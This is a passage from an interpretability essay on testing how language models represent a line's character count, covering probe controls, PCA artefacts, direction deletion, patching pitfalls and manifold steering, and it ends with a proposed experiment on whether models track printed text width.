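One could adapt the method to line length by grouping tokens by their token position in the line and shuffling the character counts within each group. If a probe trained on the real counts did no better than one trained on the shuffled counts, the first probe would have found only a token count. This test would be useful for the open models whose probes were typically off by about 16 characters.

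In their study of shapes described in code, Singh and colleagues used a different control, retraining their probes on a language model with random weights. Such a model still passes on some information about its input, so a probe can pick up surface patterns from it. The probes did much better on the trained models, which shows that training had added information that the probes could use.

### Waves from any smooth series

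Much of the evidence about the shape of the character count comes from PCA, which can produce impressive curves from data with no special structure. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), discussed in Dyer and Kording's *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), shows that PCA turns smoothly changing signals into waves, even when nothing in the data oscillates. Many different datasets can produce nearly the same waves, so the waves are weak evidence of where the data came from.

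A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose that a vector of several thousand numbers takes a small random step each time the character count rises by one, from 1 to 150. This vector wanders without any purpose. Neighbouring counts still have similar vectors, because only a few steps separate them. If t runs from 0 at the first count to 1 at the last, PCA gives approximately the following position along its k-th direction, apart from a scaling factor:

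cos(πkt), accounting for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance

When vectors drift at random, the first three principal directions account for about 83% of their variance and the first six for about 91%. A plot of the first three shows a smooth, twisting curve. Six directions capture 95% of the variance in Haiku's average count vectors, so that figure alone is weak evidence of a special design. Under random drift, the projection onto the second direction also completes exactly one wave over whatever range the researcher chose. Random drift alone could therefore explain why the helix in Sinii and Balagansky's open models turns about once per line.

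A fair control here has to be smooth, like the model's curve. Researchers could compare the curve with random drift of the kind just described, or with averages from a copy of the model with random weights. Shuffling the character counts among all the tokens would be a poor control because it destroys the smoothness as well as any real structure, so the true data would nearly always look better.

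The ringing in Haiku has the same weakness as the curve, because it would be expected from many kinds of smooth data squeezed into few dimensions. The boundary heads' alignment of counts with widths is better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues measured it from the probes' directions, without PCA, so PCA can't have created the pattern. The alignment is also evidence about what the model does with the count, which a plot of the count can't establish.

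### What a deletion removes

To show that a model needs a quantity, researchers often train a probe, delete the direction it found, and measure how much worse the model does. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the deletion replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h · w) w

This assumes that h′ no longer contains the quantity. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked this by training a new probe after the deletion, mostly in small models trained on artificial tasks. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the original probe's accuracy before the deletion and the new probe's accuracy after it were both 1.000. In a model that tracked whether it had seen an odd or even number of ones, the accuracies were 0.987 and 0.988.

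Jiang gives an example in which a model stores a quantity y twice, as h = (y, y). A probe might use only the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can recover y perfectly. The model's performance collapses if later layers rely on the first copy, but doesn't change if they rely on the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because h still contains y after the deletion.

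Both results occurred in practice. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by almost a third, even though the depth was as easy to decode as before. On the odd-or-even task, a larger pretrained model's accuracy fell by only 0.02% after the first deletion but almost vanished after a more thorough one. The small initial drop therefore didn't show that the model wasn't using the information.

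For that deletion, Jiang trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained another, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat chance. Jiang then ran the model with the subspace spanned by all the deleted directions removed. On average, this reduced the relative accuracy of the two types of pretrained model by 71% and 89%, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces of the same size. The random subspaces have to be the same size because deleting enough random directions will damage any model. On the bracket task, random deletions began to do harm at around 32 directions.

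Random directions may also be too easy a control if the model's activations hardly vary along them. Jiang therefore ran a second control, deleting random directions along which the activations varied about as much as they did along the probe's. This also had almost no effect. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so it could leave intact a quantity that the model stores in a more complicated way.

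Even completely deleting a subspace can mislead if the subspace has other uses. Deleting Haiku's count directions mainly affected line breaks, which is reassuring, but a stricter test would include the line breaks after list items, headings and lines of verse. If the subspace holds a character count, deleting it should disrupt line breaks in wrapped prose and answers about which of two strings is shorter. It should disrupt breaks after headings much less, because the count matters little there.

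### A patch through a dormant pathway

Patching avoids some of these problems because it replaces a quantity with a different value instead of removing it. But according to Jiang, Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, which can make it look as if the patch had changed a feature.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose part of a model's state consists of two numbers:

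- The first equals the character count, but no later layer uses it.
- The second would affect line breaking, but it is always zero on real text.

The model wraps text using a count stored somewhere else. After 42 characters, this part of the state is (42, 0), and after 30 characters it is (30, 0). A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, replacing the first state's component in that direction with the second state's. The result is

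(42, 0) → (36, −6)

The second number is no longer zero, so the model's line breaking changes. The patch has only switched on a pathway that is inactive on real text, but the researcher could mistake this for finding the count the model uses. A search for the most effective direction would choose this misleading diagonal, because patching along a direction at an angle θ to the first axis changes the second number by (30 − 42) sin θ cos θ, which is largest in magnitude at 45 degrees.

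Copying the whole second state, (30, 0), would have no effect, because the second number would remain zero. Researchers can therefore patch the entire state as a control. If patching one direction changes the behaviour more than this does, the patch may have activated a dormant pathway.

This problem is less likely to affect the patches in Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues added the difference between two averages of real activations, so a number that is always zero on real text is zero in that difference. It is also zero in the PCA directions of those averages. The researchers patched both the entire average vector and its six-dimensional part, and each patch changed the model's line breaking. The risk is greater for directions that researchers find by optimising for a change in the output.

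### Steering along the curve

Most patching experiments test a few separate values. But if a model represents a quantity along a curve, moving its state along that curve should take its behaviour through all the intermediate values in order. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

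They averaged the model's activations over all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the state from one answer to another in 50 steps, by two different paths. If h₀ and h₁ are the starting and final states, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s(u) is the state at position u, the paths are

straight line: (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

along the curve: s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

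with t running from 0 to 1. The straight line is the usual method of steering. On a circle of seven days, it cuts across the middle, where the states don't correspond to any day.

Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. To quantify this, the researchers fitted another curve to the model's ordinary answers, treating each as a set of probabilities. They measured how far the steered answers strayed from it, using a distance that is zero when two sets of probabilities p and q are identical:

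distance = −log Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path through ordinary answers and searching for activations that would produce it. If the model uses the curve, the search should recover roughly the same curve. The table gives the total distance from ordinary answers for each steering method, and how closely the recovered path and a straight line each matched the curve.

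| Answers | Distance, along the curve | Distance, straight line | Match (R²), recovered path | Match (R²), straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve kept the answers closer to normal in every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average. The reverse test is more demanding, because the search started from the answers and was not set up to follow the curve. Its result was weakest for ages, where the recovered path matched the curve only moderately. The researchers also limited the search to 32 of the dimensions in which they had fitted the curve, which made some resemblance more likely.

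These tasks are easier than line wrapping in one important way, because the model's answer is the day or month itself. The researchers intervened at layer 28 of 32, where the model has nearly finished computing that answer, so we would expect the states there to correspond closely to the answers. A character count, by contrast, is an intermediate quantity that the model uses to decide something else, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave such quantities to future work.

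Gurnee and colleagues came close to this test in Haiku when they patched in the average vectors for a range of counts, since those averages lie on the curve, but they didn't compare the results with those from a straight path. On a 50-character line, moving the count along the curve from 20 to 50 should make a line break likely only near the end. A straight path between the same two states would pass through points that don't correspond to any count, so the probability could rise too early or fluctuate. If both paths worked equally well, the curve's shape would matter less than the researchers think.

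### Capacities that a test can miss

A model can represent something and make little use of it. Singh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues in which models read a random walk, a sequence of steps between neighbouring points on a hidden map. The models came to represent the map's layout but largely failed to use that representation. A probe would have detected the layout, but a representation that the model hardly uses would not count as an implicit perceptual capacity.

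Wurgaft and colleagues got a more positive result with a similar task. They assigned arbitrary words to a grid of 25 squares and gave the model the sequence of words from a random walk across it. They then fitted a surface to the model's activations and shifted the activations along it in one direction. The predicted words moved in the corresponding direction on the grid, with little movement in the other direction. The two findings are compatible if models use a map to continue the walk but not for other purposes. A claim that a model uses a representation should therefore specify the task.

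Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a model lacks a capacity because their test didn't bring it out. For example, someone who tested Haiku with a single line would conclude that it can't wrap text, when it actually needs earlier lines to estimate the width. A fair test varies the amount of context and the form of the task, and includes a task of similar difficulty that the model is known to perform. If the model fails the known task too, the test is probably at fault.

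Interventions can also fail to detect a capacity that the model uses. Deleting one copy of a quantity may have no effect if the model uses another copy, as in Jiang's example. A patch may fail because the model needs other changes too. When Todd and colleagues copied sharper month representations into Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, although the training that sharpened them had doubled accuracy. Technical mistakes can have the same effect. Jiang points out that software for some models returns a layer's output and the running total separately, so a researcher may train a probe on one and intervene on the other.

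### A proposed test: does a model track printed width?

Gurnee and colleagues mention in a footnote that a model could try to work out whether a document used a proportional font, in which an "m" takes up more room than an "i". It could then track the printed width of a line instead of its character count. The idea is plausible because training data includes scanned articles, whose line breaks may come from the printed page. In such text, lines with many m's and w's hold fewer characters, so a model could learn the relative widths of letters from text alone. Nobody has reported running the test proposed below.

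The first step is to make lines that have the same number of characters but different printed widths. A real test would take the widths from published measurements of a common font. This example uses simplified widths: f, i, j, l, r, t and the space are 1 unit wide, m and w are 3 units, and all other letters are 2 units. The phrases "still fit little tiles" and "women saw common swans" both have 22 characters, with words of the same lengths in the same order, but the first is 26 units wide and the second is 47.

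Whole lines of sensible prose would differ less in average character width. Suppose they average 1.33 units per character with narrow letters, 1.6 with an ordinary mixture and 2 with wide letters. A column 80 units wide then holds 60, 50 or 40 characters per line.

The model also needs earlier lines from which to learn the rule. Half the prompts would have earlier lines wrapped at 50 characters, and half would have earlier lines wrapped at 80 units. Both kinds must include some narrow and some wide lines, since ordinary lines would come to about 50 characters under either rule. The final line is narrow or wide, and the researcher records where the model first predicts a line break. Ignoring the few characters lost because lines end at whole words, the predictions are:

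| Earlier lines wrapped at | Final line | Break if the model counts characters | Break if it can track printed width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | Narrow | 50 | 50 |
| 50 characters | Wide | 50 | 50 |
| 80 units | Narrow | 50–60 | 60 |
| 80 units | Wide | 50–60 | 40 |

The range of 50–60 reflects the uncertainty about how models combine earlier lines. A model that used their average length would break at about 50 characters, and one that used the longest would break at about 60. Either way, it would treat narrow and wide lines alike. The quantity to measure is therefore

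D = (narrow − wide, after 80-unit lines) − (narrow − wide, after 50-character lines)

where each term is an average break point. Counting characters predicts that D is 0, and tracking printed width predicts that it is 20. Subtracting the second difference removes any effect of the wording that has nothing to do with the wrapping rule. The narrow and wide lines should also have the same number of tokens and lead to the same next word, so that neither can explain the result. If individual break points scatter by about 15 characters, 900 prompts of each of the four kinds would determine D to within about 2 characters.

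**The probe.** Printed width rises with the character count, so a probe for width could succeed by finding the count. It should instead predict how much wider or narrower a line is than expected:

r = printed width − 1.6 × character count

One control would shuffle r among lines with the same numbers of characters and tokens. A second would use invented fonts, made by randomly reassigning the widths among the letters. Models encode a good deal of information about the letters in their tokens, and a probe might add this up to get the width in any font. If the probe decoded widths in the invented fonts as well as in the real one, it would show only that the model represents letters. To support the claim, the probe would have to do better on the real font than on nearly all the invented ones.

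**The intervention.** At 38 characters, a narrow line is about 51 units wide and a wide line is 76. In a column of 80 units, many words would still fit on the first line but hardly any on the second. The researcher would average the activations for each kind of line and patch the narrow line:

patched activation = original activation − μ(38 characters, 51 units) + μ(38 characters, 76 units)

When earlier lines wrapped at 80 units, this patch should make a line break much more likely. When they wrapped at 50 characters, it should change little, because 12 characters remain in both cases. The same patch made from an invented font should have a smaller effect, as should a patch of equal size in a random direction. Predictions of words in the middle of a line should hardly change. The researcher should also patch whole states from real wide lines to check for a dormant pathway. Finally, the researcher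 should increase the width from 51 to 76 units in small steps to check that a line break becomes likely only as the column fills up.

Finally, the researcher could test for a predicted failure by wrapping the earlier lines in a made-up font where i, l and t are wide and m and w are narrow. A final line full of i's and l's should then break after fewer characters than one full of m's and w's. A model that learned its letter widths from ordinary fonts would break the line of i's and l's too late. A model that counts characters would break both lines after about the same number of characters, and one that can work out the widths from the earlier lines would break both in the right place.

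The claim would be refuted for a particular model if D stayed close to zero across several column widths and with plenty of earlier lines. This result would count only if the same model passed a simpler test by moving its line breaks to the right places when the researcher changes the limit from 50 characters to 40 or 60. If D were close to 20 but the probe did no better than with invented fonts and the patch had no effect, the model would be behaving as if it tracked printed width, but the researchers would not have found how it does so.
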